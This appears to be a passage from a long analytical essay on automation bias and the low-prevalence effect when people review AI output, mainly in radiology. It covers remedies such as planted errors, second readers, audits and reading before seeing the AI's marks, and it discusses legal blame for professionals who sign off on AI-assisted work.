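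Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct ones presumably helped the radiologists. Still, the system was wrong almost a third of the time, so the rarity of errors can't explain why people followed it.

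The effect of trust can also be distinguished from that of rarity because rarity makes people less willing to report a target, while a trusted AI can make them more willing. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

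*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that AuntMinnie reported, in which radiologists' median catch rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark a cancer. The researchers also tracked the radiologists' eyes. Ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong in 28 of them, missing 14 of the 40 cancers and marking something suspicious in 14 of the 20 healthy women.

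The set included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader found 10 of them without the AI and 5 or 6 with it. Readers also made slightly fewer fixations, or pauses of the eye, when they read these cases with the AI (0.44 a second instead of 0.47). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers think this reflects less effort spent searching, and that they found no change in eye movements when the AI was right.

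The eye-tracking result is weak evidence for that explanation. A 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the catches. The rate also doesn't show whether the readers ever looked at the cancer, so it can't distinguish an incomplete search from a cancer that the reader saw and dismissed.

The median share of the healthy women marked by the AI that readers correctly passed rose from 21% to 39%, although it should have fallen if readers simply followed the AI. Readers therefore recalled fewer women in both groups, which suggests that they became more reluctant to recall women overall in the second round. If their reluctance had grown by the same amount for the cancers as for these healthy women, their catch rate would have fallen from 71% to about 51%. Only the remaining 12 points of the drop would then need another explanation, though these are rough figures from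 14 cases in each group.

Readers may have trusted the AI's numerical scores more than its marks, which could explain why a mark made them less suspicious. The AI marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, and a reader may find a score that low reassuring. AuntMinnie reports that the AI marked areas with scores of 35 and 10 in one healthy woman's images. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something for recall without the AI, but only two did with it.

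AI support doesn't always reduce the attention radiologists give to a cancer. Hall (2025) reports a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms and looked longer at the areas with lesions when an AI helped them. The share of cancers they caught did not change.

### The wording of the AI's message

If trust in the AI's verdict matters, changing how the AI expresses it should change what people miss, even if the images and the AI's mistakes stay the same. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested this in four experiments with 152 people who were not medical experts. Each person looked through 300 mammograms, 30 of which had a cancer pasted in (10% prevalence). The AI classified two thirds of the images correctly. It flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 normal images.

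Flagged images carried the message "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". Unflagged images had no message in two of the experiments, and "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" in the other two. Participants had to confirm each answer, so a hasty key press can't explain the misses.

Overall, people missed more cancers when the AI had not flagged them and raised more false alarms when it had flagged a normal image. Patterson and Kunar call this over-reliance, but a rational reader would do the same to some degree, because 18% of the flagged images contained a cancer, compared with 5% of the others. A reader who knew this should demand less evidence before reporting a cancer on a flagged image.

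People missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only the suspicious ones did. This effect of the wording is harder to justify, because "Cancer Absent" adds no information if people know that the AI flags every image it suspects. Showing "Cancer Present" on suspicious images alone led to the fewest misses, with no significant difference in false alarms. Prevalence and the AI's accuracy were the same in all four experiments, so the rarity of cancer can't explain the difference.

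Some caution is needed because each experiment used different people, and Patterson and Kunar have no explanation for one result. When the AI put the label "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images, people missed more of the cancers it had flagged than of those it had not flagged.

They also had no group that worked without an AI, so the experiments can't show whether the AI helped or harmed overall. They cite earlier experiments that did make this comparison, using marks drawn on the image. People in those experiments missed more cancers when the marks didn't point to them than when there were no marks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* similarly summarizes the research as showing that accurate prompts weaken the low-prevalence effect, while inaccurate ones lead to more missed cancers.

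### Errors far more common than in real use

Apart from Anthropic's, these studies made AI errors much more common than they are in most real work.

| Study | What people checked | How often the AI was wrong | Result when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands | Once per session, or less than 2% of prompts in long sessions | 14% refused |
| Dong and colleagues | Ratings of videos | At least 28% | 44% of planted errors caught |
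| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code | 67%, half of it silently | 39% of silent defects fixed |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammogram categories | 24% | 20% to 46% rated correctly |
| Taib and colleagues | Marks on mammograms | 47% | 39% of AI-missed cancers caught |
| Patterson and Kunar | Messages about mammograms | 33% | Misses varied with the wording |

By contrast, *Flow-by-Flow* cites rates below 4% each for invented content and omissions in AI-written clinical summaries. Researchers have a practical reason to plant more errors than this, because at a rate of 2%, each of Dong and colleagues' experts would have seen only two or three bad scores among 120.

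The catch rates cannot be compared directly because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. Together, they show that people can miss half or more of an AI's errors even when those errors are common, so errors need not be rare for confirmation review to fail.

Rarer errors would probably make matters worse. Suppose Dong and colleagues' experts became stricter as errors became rarer, at the same rate as the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' mammography study. If 2% of the AI's ratings were wrong instead of 28%, the experts' catch rate would fall from 44% to about 33%. On that rough estimate, most of the misses at 2% would also have happened at 28%, because the errors were hard to recognise or the AI's reasons were persuasive. But the estimate assumes that the experts would trust the AI no more than before, and they would have much better grounds for trust after seeing 49 good ratings for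 every bad one.

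## Ways to keep rare errors detectable, and what they cost

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people miss fewer rare targets, including forcing them to answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that raised the catch rate was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common.

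### Bursts of frequent targets

Chen and Howe (2016) describe the bursts in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People first practised on 300 X-ray images of luggage, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 images without feedback, with targets in 2% of them. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and told people whether they had been right. With the bursts, people did not miss a larger share of the rare targets than of the common ones.

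They also raised more false alarms, and discriminability (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts mainly kept people's criterion from becoming stricter. The 400 additional images made the job 40% longer, not counting any time spent following up the false alarms. Bursts did improve discriminability for the cytologists Evans and colleagues tested and for the newly trained airport officers. Chen and Howe think this is because rarity had lowered d′ in those two tasks, so the bursts could restore it.

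The benefit fades within a few dozen searches, so an organisation would have to keep repeating the bursts. If it reviews both piles, it could perhaps do this without adding reviews by alternating between flagged and cleared items, since it has to read the flagged ones anyway. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports persistent effects of this kind in decisions about skin lesions. However, prevalence in the flagged pile would have to be fairly high. In the earlier worked example it was only 8.8%, far below the 50% in the bursts.

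Another of the 2007 experiments helps to answer whether finding water bottles keeps an airport screener ready for weapons. Chen and Howe report that a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. When people were looking for any kind of tool, however, a frequent tool did help them find a rare one. (This is a second partial success that the other summary leaves out.)

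### Planted targets spread through the work

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared giving people a burst of extra searches with scattering planted targets among their ordinary searches. They had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T present in 10% of ordinary searches. Each student did 250 ordinary searches with nothing added and another 250 with 50 extra searches that came with feedback. Half of the students got the extra searches in one burst, with a target in every second display, while the other half got them at random points, with a target in every display.

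Both methods raised the catch rate by about the same amount. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, but people took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no target. Most of the added time came from the additional searches, each followed by three seconds of feedback. By a rough count, these searches made the session 40% to 50% longer.

The benefit was limited in later experiments in the series, where people searched for both a T and an O. Planted targets helped most with whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye-tracking showed that people's eyes were drawn more strongly to shapes that resembled the planted targets, but people did not look at more items or become more lenient. Feedback mattered less than the impression that targets were common.

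An organisation that plants errors in AI output to keep reviewers alert can only plant the kinds it already knows about. If it plants invented citations in draft briefs, lawyers may become better at spotting them but no better at noticing a missing precedent.

### Fake weapons at airports

Threat image projection, the software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags, is the best-established use of planted items. When a screener reports a fake, the system immediately reveals that it was one. The screeners in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* caught 88% of the fakes at their airport. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose catch rate is too low, and those screeners can't resume work until they pass a test.

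It is less clear that the fakes help screeners find real weapons. Becker and colleagues suggest they might, but note that airports have so far used them mainly for training and monitoring. And if fakes appear in 4% of images, weapons are still rare enough to cause a strong low-prevalence effect.

The 88% may also overstate screeners' performance. When 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, they judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag. If screeners caught all the unrealistic images, their catch rate for the rest would be about 82%. Screeners might also learn to look for signs of a fake instead of signs of a weapon.

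Planting errors in documents is riskier than showing reviewers fake weapons, which exist only on the screen. A wrong dose planted in a real letter could reach a patient if the reviewer misses it and nobody takes it out, so the system has to plant the error in a copy or block the letter until someone has corrected it. Anthropic's test avoided the problem by changing only the text of the permission prompt.

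### Planted tumours or a second reader

Breast-screening programmes that already pay for two readers could use the second reader's time for planted cases instead. Chen and Howe tested this with students. In the ordinary arrangement, modelled on screening in the Australian state of Victoria, two people searched each image and a third decided when they disagreed. In the alternative, only one person searched each image but also saw many additional images that all contained a target, which raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%. The students knew about the additional images, because a hospital couldn't hide them from its radiologists.

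In the first experiment, the target was a faint letter T on a noisy background. Planted targets probably raised the catch rate, but there was only weak evidence that they raised discriminability. With planted targets, people who found nothing searched for 22.8 seconds before giving up, compared with 13.5 seconds in the ordinary arrangement.

The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Catches probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and discriminability didn't improve. Chen and Howe concluded that planted cases were not worth testing in a clinic.

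That conclusion is reasonable for programmes that can afford two readers. It applies less clearly to those that can't, because nobody in the experiments worked alone without planted images. One reader with planted images achieved about the same discriminability as two readers without them, which may well be better than one reader alone without them. The experiments were small, with seven pairs of initial searchers in each. The rules for a final "yes" also differed. With planted images, two reviewers in turn could confirm a suspected target, so the second could accept a false alarm that the first had rejected.

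### Feedback from a richer set than the work itself

The strongest test in a working operation took place on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, had 290 users decide whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, a kind of cancerous cell. Two thirds of the images stood for the real work, and 20% of these were blasts in every condition. Users received feedback only on the other third, where blasts made up either 20% or 50%. (Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.)

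When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, individual users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the real work and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When the feedback contained a higher share of blasts, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. This took only a fairly modest increase in the overall share of blasts, from 20% to 30%.

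Seeing more blasts may not be the only reason. Users who answered yes or no won prizes for their accuracy on the feedback images, and they couldn't tell in advance which images those were. Like the ideal reviewer, a user who wants to win should be stricter about answering yes when blasts are rarer. The feedback set with more blasts therefore also changed the incentives. An employer who copies the method should probably also judge reviewers on a balanced set.

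These results also suggest why it matters which items reviewers get feedback on. Caruso and colleagues found that constant feedback tends to make people stricter when targets are rare. Feedback summaries at the end of a block showed no such effect, but all the evidence on those comes from one publication.

Some experimenters have raised the apparent prevalence by giving people false feedback. Schwark and colleagues told participants that they had missed a target in 20% of the displays where they had correctly answered "absent". The catch rate rose, and so did false alarms. This method requires no planted items, but a radiologist who looked up one of the supposed misses would have little reason to believe the next report of a miss.

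### Correcting the answers afterwards

An organisation can also leave reviewers as strict as they are and correct their answers later. Half of the DiagnosUs users estimated the probability that a cell was a blast, rather than answering yes or no. Under the 20% feedback, the group averages were too low. When the average was roughly 29% to 43%, about three quarters of the cells were blasts.

Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to estimate a correction,

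$$\ln\frac{q'}{1-q'} = a\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + b$$

where $q$ is the stated probability and $q'$ the corrected one. A positive $b$ raises every estimate, and $a$ stretches or compresses the differences between them. They corrected each person's answers first, averaged nine people's answers for each image, and then corrected the averages.

Under the 20% feedback, a majority of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts. The corrected averages missed about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Correcting each person separately, without the second step, made things worse, with individuals missing almost 60%. This is likely because an unsure person's honest estimate is close to the prevalence of 20%, which counts as a "no" if the cut-off is 50%.

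The method requires nine answers per item and many items with known answers. That may be practical for blood cells that take seconds to judge, but not for 40-page files.

### Making people search more thoroughly

Searchers in Peltier and Becker's experiment never looked at most of the targets they missed, but attempts to make people look longer have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at didn't make their search more thorough or reduce the low-prevalence effect. Presenting the display in two halves didn't help either. Filming people improved their detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained.

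Apparently, people who expect to find nothing can be forced to take longer without searching any better. Requiring reviewers to scroll to the last page before they can click "approve" is therefore unlikely to help much.

### Reading before the AI's marks appear

When trust in the AI is the main problem, reviewers can form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. US regulators require this for some breast-screening software, and the MASAI trial did the same. In earlier experiments by Drew and colleagues, people looking for a rare letter could click on part of the display to get the computer's opinion. This reduced the harm from wrong marks compared with having no computer, but nobody compared it directly with marks that appeared immediately.

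Kunar (2022) made that comparison in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, with students who each read 1,000 mammograms per condition, 10% of which showed a cancer. The simulated AI marked 60 of the 100 cancers correctly, marked the wrong place in 20 and left the other 20 unmarked.

In the first experiment, students could answer on their own and then choose whether to see the marks. They chose to see them only 34% of the time. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared immediately, but their false alarm rate was 17% rather than 30%.

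In the second, all students gave their own answer first and then always saw the marks before confirming or changing it. This reduced misses from 29% to 21% without a significant change in false alarms. Students missed fewer cancers when the AI had marked the wrong place, but they missed more when it was right (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon their first answer.

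When the AI had not marked a cancerous image at all, reading first made no significant difference. These are the cancers that an AI filter would wrongly clear, so reading first may do little to catch them. And if a better AI marked 95 of 100 cancers correctly, the loss from reading first on those could outweigh the gain on the rest.

The second look added little time, averaging about half a second compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, partly because the students read mammograms far faster than any radiologist would. A second look at drafted text takes much more work. A lawyer can't form an independent view of a brief without doing much of the research that the AI was meant to save.

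### Naming the most suspicious item

Another remedy removes the option of answering "absent". Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which, for every display, people had to pick the item that looked most like the target, whether or not they thought it was the target. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and when a target was present, people often picked it.

The drawback is that every display without a target now produces a wrong pick. Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to fix this by asking people, after each pick, whether the item was really a target. The low-prevalence effect came back in their answers, so forcing people to pick something may keep them searching, but it doesn't stop them from doubting what they have found.

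The method could still work where a quick and reliable check can answer the second question. A lawyer could pick the most doubtful-looking citation in each draft, and a clerk or a database could look it up. If 10 of 1,000 drafts contain an invented citation, this takes 1,000 look-ups to find at most 10. That may be acceptable if each look-up takes a few seconds, but not in breast screening, where the equivalent is to recall every woman.

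### Rewards, selection and breaks

Paying people for rare finds should lower their criterion, because they lose the reward when they miss one. Rewards helped in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, but not enough to outweigh the effect of prevalence. A bonus large enough to do that could also tempt reviewers to report almost everything, unless they were penalized for false alarms.

Employers could instead choose people who are good at finding rare targets. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 students looked for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays and caught 40% of the targets on average. About an hour of tests explained 52% of the variation in their accuracy. The tests measured visual memory, vigilance, control of attention, introversion and the ability to find the same letter when it was common.

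That last test was by far the most useful, and its correlation of 0.67 means it could explain about 45% of the variation by itself. This is convenient because an employer can test someone on common targets in minutes, while a test on realistically rare ones would take thousands of images.

Unlike bursts, selection doesn't seem to increase false alarms. The students who scored well on the tests raised no more of them than the others did, and they caught more targets. But they also searched longer before giving up, so a team of such people would get through fewer items. These results come from students searching for letters, and the study didn't check its predictions on a new group. Even the better searchers would probably still do worse on rare targets than on common ones.

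Breaks and rotation can restore attention that has lapsed, as the half-hour break did for Mackworth's observers, but they don't make targets more common. They are therefore most useful for people who watch a live agent or can't set their own pace. Caps on the daily caseload help in the same way if they let people slow down. The English mammogram readers, whose detection held up well, would probably have gained little from more breaks.

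### A second reader

Two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which limits how much a second reviewer helps. If their misses were unrelated, two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91%. Chen and Howe report that pairs in the 2007 experiments did no better than the better searcher alone. Kunar describes a later study in which a second reader did reduce misses. Two people who read mammograms in the same room became better at telling cancers from normal tissue, while two who read separately mainly became more willing, as a pair, to flag possible cancers.

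It also matters how an organisation combines the answers. If each of three reviewers has a catch rate of $h$ and their misses are unrelated, a majority vote catches

$$h^3 + 3h^2(1-h)$$

of the errors. At $h$ = 70% this comes to 78%, but at 40% it falls to 35%, which is worse than one reviewer alone. Epping and colleagues saw this happen in data from students who judged blood cells at a prevalence of 10%. Individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes of seven missed even more. When errors are so rare that most reviewers miss them, an organisation should act on a report from any one reviewer. With three reviewers at 40%, this would catch 78%, but it could nearly triple the false alarms.

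A second reader must check many cleared items to find each error. In the earlier example, the filter catches 95% of bad items and leaves 50 among the 89,150 it clears. If the first reader catches 60% of these, 20 remain. A second reader who also catches 60% would find 12 of the 20, or about one for every 7,400 items read. They would find fewer if the two readers tend to miss the same errors.

### A second machine check, or no human at all

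A second automated check can make the reading far more efficient. Suppose it flags half of the 50 bad items in the cleared pile and 1% of the good ones. A person then has 916 items to read, of which 25, or 2.7%, are bad. At a catch rate of around 70%, they would find 17 or 18 of the bad items.

A reviewer who reads all 89,150 cleared items and catches 60% of the errors would find 30, but that takes almost 100 times as much reading. It also assumes that the reviewer can still catch 60% over that many items. The earlier estimate for an ideal reviewer who minimises total errors was 6%, or 3 items. PRAIM's safety net worked in a similar way.

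A second check helps only if it finds errors that the first one misses. A copy of the same model with a different prompt may miss the same errors, whereas a citation database makes different mistakes from the language model that drafted the brief.

The cheapest arrangement is to have no human review the cases the filter clears, as in AITIC. An organisation that chooses this accepts whatever the filter misses, and needs some other way to find out how much it misses.

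### Measuring a reviewer's catch rate

Planted errors can also show how many errors reviewers normally catch. The number needed for a margin of error $e$, with 95% confidence, is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,h(1-h)}{e^2}$$

For a catch rate $h$ near 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this comes to 81 planted errors.

Planting that many errors changes the catch rate they are supposed to measure. At the cleared pile's prevalence of 0.056%, 10,000 items contain between 5 and 6 real errors. Adding 81 raises the prevalence to about 0.9%, roughly 15 times as high. If reviewers adjust as the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study did, someone who normally catches 60% of errors would catch about 70% during the test, and the manager would overestimate the normal catch rate.

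The organisation would have to spread the 81 over about 145,000 items to avoid more than doubling the number of errors. The catch rate would then rise by only two or three points, and a small team might need years to read that many items.

Epping and colleagues recommend using separate sets of items to measure the catch rate and to give people feedback. Errors in the measurement set should be as rare as in the real work, while the feedback set can contain as many as it takes to keep people alert. This separation matters less if an organisation always plants errors at a high rate, because the higher prevalence is then part of the job and the measured catch rate is the real one. However, reviewers then have more to read and probably raise more false alarms.

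### Auditing a pile that nobody reads

The organisation can have people carefully check a random sample of an unread pile. If they find no errors among $n$ items, the organisation can be 95% confident that the pile's error rate is below about $3/n$. For a sample of 3,000 items, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows up to 89 errors in a pile of 89,150.

A sample with no errors can rule out a very bad filter, but it can't confirm that the filter catches 95% of bad items. The cleared pile in the example contains 50 errors, so a sample of 3,000 would contain one or two on average, and about one sample in five would contain none.

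The calculation also assumes that the auditors miss nothing, although errors are just as rare for them as for any other reviewer. If they catch only a share $h$ of the errors in the sample, the limit becomes

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,h}$$

| Auditors' catch rate | Limit on the error rate if they find none in 3,000 items | Items needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
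| 70% | 0.14% | 4,300 |
| 60% | 0.17% | 5,000 |
| 30% | 0.33% | 10,000 |

If the auditors do find errors, the organisation should divide by their catch rate in the same way. Two errors in 3,000 items suggest a rate of 0.067% if the auditors are perfect and 0.095% if they catch 70%. The organisation should also have someone confirm each reported error before counting it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, the auditors would wrongly report about 18 good items, many more than the one or two real errors in the sample.

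Planted errors are useful in an audit and don't have the earlier drawback. An audit is meant to find out what is in the pile, so it does no harm if the auditors are more alert than ordinary reviewers. Adding 81 known errors to the 3,000 items raises the prevalence to 2.7%, which should help the auditors, and measures their catch rate under audit conditions. If they find 57 of the 81, their catch rate is 70%, give or take 10 points. A cautious organisation would use 60% in the formula.

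This correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Errors that get past a good filter are likely to be harder to find than those made up for a test, so the measured catch rate may be too high. Planting errors that the filter has missed before, such as those found through complaints, would be better.

Two auditors who check the same sample separately can estimate how many errors they both missed, without using planted errors. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same. The first auditor found 8 of the second's 10, or 80%. If those 12 errors are about 80% of the total, there are about 15 in all. Together the auditors found 14, so about one remains. This estimate assumes that their misses are unrelated. If both tend to overlook the same subtle errors, more than one remains, and comparing their results won't reveal it.

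## What can be asked of the professional who signs

When an AI error gets through, the reviewer who signed the letter or report is the easiest person to blame. The argument for blaming the reviewer less is that a duty to catch errors is fair only if the reviewer has a reasonable chance of catching them. That chance depends on how common errors are, how fast the work arrives and whether reviewers ever hear about their misses. The organisation that installs the AI filter largely controls these conditions, so on this argument it should take more of the blame. Each of these premises can be disputed.

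### A fair chance of catching the error

Employers and clients pay professionals to be more careful than average, so experiments showing that students miss rare targets are not enough to excuse a professional who does the same. But experienced radiologists miss them too, and employers and clients can't expect a level of detection that nobody achieves, whatever they pay. A reasonable standard is what a competent colleague would catch under the same conditions.

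This standard protects people who checked properly and still missed something. A doctor who reads a drafted letter carefully but overlooks one wrong dose has a much better excuse than a lawyer who never looks up the citations in an AI-drafted brief. The lawyer would very likely have found an invented citation by looking them up, however rare invented citations are.

A patient can still be compensated when the doctor is blamed less, because a hospital or insurer can pay for the harm without anyone deciding that the doctor was careless.

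### What the reviewer knows and can refuse

Professionals know that filters fail, but this knowledge seems to help them stay on guard less than one would hope. When Mackworth's observers were urged to be especially attentive, their performance still declined, and Dong and colleagues' experts missed more than half of the planted errors after a warning that the AI could be wrong.

Rarity is only a partial excuse for a miss. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study still caught 70% of the cancers in the clinic, which most people would call a fair chance. The excuse is stronger when a fast pace, missing feedback and a reassuring AI verdict add to the effect of rarity.

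A reviewer who distrusts the filter could also re-check a sample of the items it cleared. In the earlier example, about one cleared item in 1,800 is bad, so a sample of 100 would include a bad one only about 5% of the time. One person's spot checks will therefore rarely reveal a problem, but the organisation can pool the checks of many reviewers over many months.

Refusing to sign is much easier for some reviewers than for others. A senior partner can hold back a brief until there is time to check it, while a clerk who has to approve 400 benefit decisions by five o'clock may lose the job by refusing. A self-employed lawyer who chose the AI tool and accepted the deadline also set the working conditions, so those conditions are almost no excuse for that lawyer.

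The organisation also has a defence. In the earlier example, a good filter cut missed errors from 300 to about 20, and it would be odd to blame a hospital for making errors rare. But it is fair to ask the hospital to justify the pace of review, the lack of feedback and any failure to find out how many errors its reviewers catch. Planted items can provide some evidence of that catch rate.

Radiologists are divided about who should be responsible when an AI system causes harm. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

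Reviewers who no longer fear blame may stop reading. Employers can reduce this risk by holding reviewers responsible for the checks they control, such as opening the file and looking up the citations, without punishing every miss.

### How much one miss proves

A single miss is weak evidence of carelessness when careful people often miss the same kind of error. Suppose one reviewer in ten approves everything without looking, the other nine are careful, and all ten receive the same number of errors. The chance that a miss came from the careless reviewer depends on how many errors the careful ones catch.

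| Careful reviewers' catch rate | Chance that the person who missed an error is careless |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 70% | 27% |
| 40% | 16% |

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a reviewer is careless, and the reviewer then misses an error. If careful reviewers catch 95% of errors, the miss is good reason to investigate. If they catch only 40%, it should barely change the manager's estimate.

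A longer record is much more informative. A careful reviewer with a catch rate of 40% would almost never miss 20 unrelated errors in a row. A log showing that someone approved a 40-page file two seconds after opening it is even better evidence, whether or not the file contained an error.

### The expert who knows the answer

The reviewer saw the bad item among hundreds or thousands of clean ones. An expert witness in a lawsuit may see only that item, and already knows that someone missed something in it. For the expert, prevalence is close to 100%, so even a faint shadow is worth reporting.

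Littlefair and colleagues measured this advantage, according to Health Imaging. Radiologists read chest X-rays both normally and in an "expert witness" condition, in which they knew about a later tumour and which lung lobe it was in. With this knowledge they located more nodules, but they also raised more false alarms in that lobe, so some of the gain came with a greater willingness to see something there. Littlefair and colleagues concluded that such bias is inevitable when the expert knows the outcome.

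*Expert Witness Blinding Strategies to Mitigate Bias in Radiology Malpractice Cases* (2014), a literature review, describes two problems related to hindsight bias. Contextual bias comes from surrounding information, such as which side hired the expert. Outcome bias leads people to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly.

The court needs to know whether a competent reviewer would have found the error without being told to look. An expert's statement that the error is clearly visible may be true, but it does not establish this.

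### Re-reading without the answer

Richard Semelka, a radiologist at the University of North Carolina, and his colleagues tried to answer that question for one lawsuit. According to Live Science's *Use of Expert Testimony Questioned in Malpractice*, they asked 31 radiologists to read six CT scans as they would in an emergency room. Five showed a range of emergency injuries, and the sixth was a spine scan from the lawsuit. The radiologists didn't know which scan came from the lawsuit.

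Expert witnesses in the lawsuit had identified three findings on the spine scan. HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions* reports that none of the 31 radiologists found either the fracture of one vertebra or the 1-millimetre widening of the joints at another. Nineteen (61%) found the third finding, a fracture at that second vertebra. In a major trauma case that had not led to a lawsuit, 30 of the 31 found everything, so they were evidently reading with some care.

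None of the 31 readers found either of the two subtle signs, so it is unlikely that more than about 9% of similar radiologists would have. That is good evidence that missing them was not negligent. The 61% detection rate for the fracture is harder to use, because a competent radiologist could easily be among the 39% who missed it. The study also covered only one lawsuit, so it can't show how often expert witnesses demand too much.

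Semelka proposed that courts use such panels to set the standard of care. Health Imaging's *AJR* lists the safeguards in his method, including a control case, a reasonable deadline and a $100 payment to encourage proper reading. In AuntMinnie's *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony*, Berlin calls the idea "impractical and naive" because juries hear one expert from each side.

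Courts could start with a smaller step by having the experts they already use read the disputed scan without knowing it is disputed. *Bias in Radiology Litigation* (2021), from the MPL Association, a trade association for malpractice insurers, describes a way to disguise the scan as a routine current examination. The article also cites experiments by Robertson and Yokum in which mock jurors found blinded experts significantly more credible. Those experts didn't know which side had hired them, which is different from not knowing that someone missed a finding.

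Semelka's panel removed the expert's hindsight but not the effect of prevalence. At least five of its six scans showed injuries, whereas a reviewer checking items the AI has cleared might see one error in 1,800. The reviewer therefore has a strong defence if such a panel misses the finding, but a panel that mostly finds it is weaker evidence against the reviewer, because the reviewer worked under much harder conditions.

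To match even 1% prevalence, each reader would have to read about 99 normal scans for every disputed one. With 31 readers, that means 3,100 readings for one lawsuit. Hiding the disputed scan in the readers' ordinary work would require far fewer extra readings, because that work already includes the normal scans. A hospital could test a disputed AI-drafted letter the same way, by placing a copy in other doctors' queues and blocking it from being sent. The copy would have to show the same AI verdict the original reviewer saw, since that verdict may have contributed to the miss.

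### How mock jurors assign blame

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the AI's verdict affects how much blame a radiologist receives. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University asked members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), they randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had used AI, and the researchers varied whether it detected the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates.

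*AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells radiology AI, gives figures from the study of 1,334 US adults.

| Share who held the radiologist liable | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it, and participants learned that half of its flags were false | 48.8% | Not given in the post |

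The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each case. If the groups were equal in size, each percentage comes from roughly 130 people and has a margin of error of about eight points, so the differences between the first two rows are unlikely to be due to chance.

It makes some sense to blame a radiologist more for missing an abnormality that the AI flagged, because a flag is a reason to look again. That reason is stronger when flags are more often right. In the earlier example, 91% of flags are false, and in breast screening the figure can be around 98%. Jurors who learned this would presumably be more lenient than jurors told that 50% of flags are false.

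A professional who reviews cases the AI has cleared is in the position of a radiologist who missed an abnormality that the AI also missed. Participants blamed that radiologist less, but at least half still held the radiologist liable.

Jurors who think this way give doctors a reason to agree with the AI. Overruling a flag is legally risky if the AI was right, while accepting its "normal" verdict offers some protection if it was wrong. Research on treatment advice suggests the same. In Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2,000 US adults each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and whose decision then harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the US evidence as showing that lay jurors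 are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. They note that some legal systems leave this judgement to court-appointed experts, who may react differently.

The order of work can also affect blame. In a follow-up by Bernstein's team, nearly 300 mock jurors heard about a missed brain bleed that caused irreversible brain damage. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that jurors were less inclined to find liability if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than if the radiologist had read it only after the AI flagged it. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. Those are the misses that matter among scans the AI has cleared, and reading first made no significant difference to them in Kunar's experiment.

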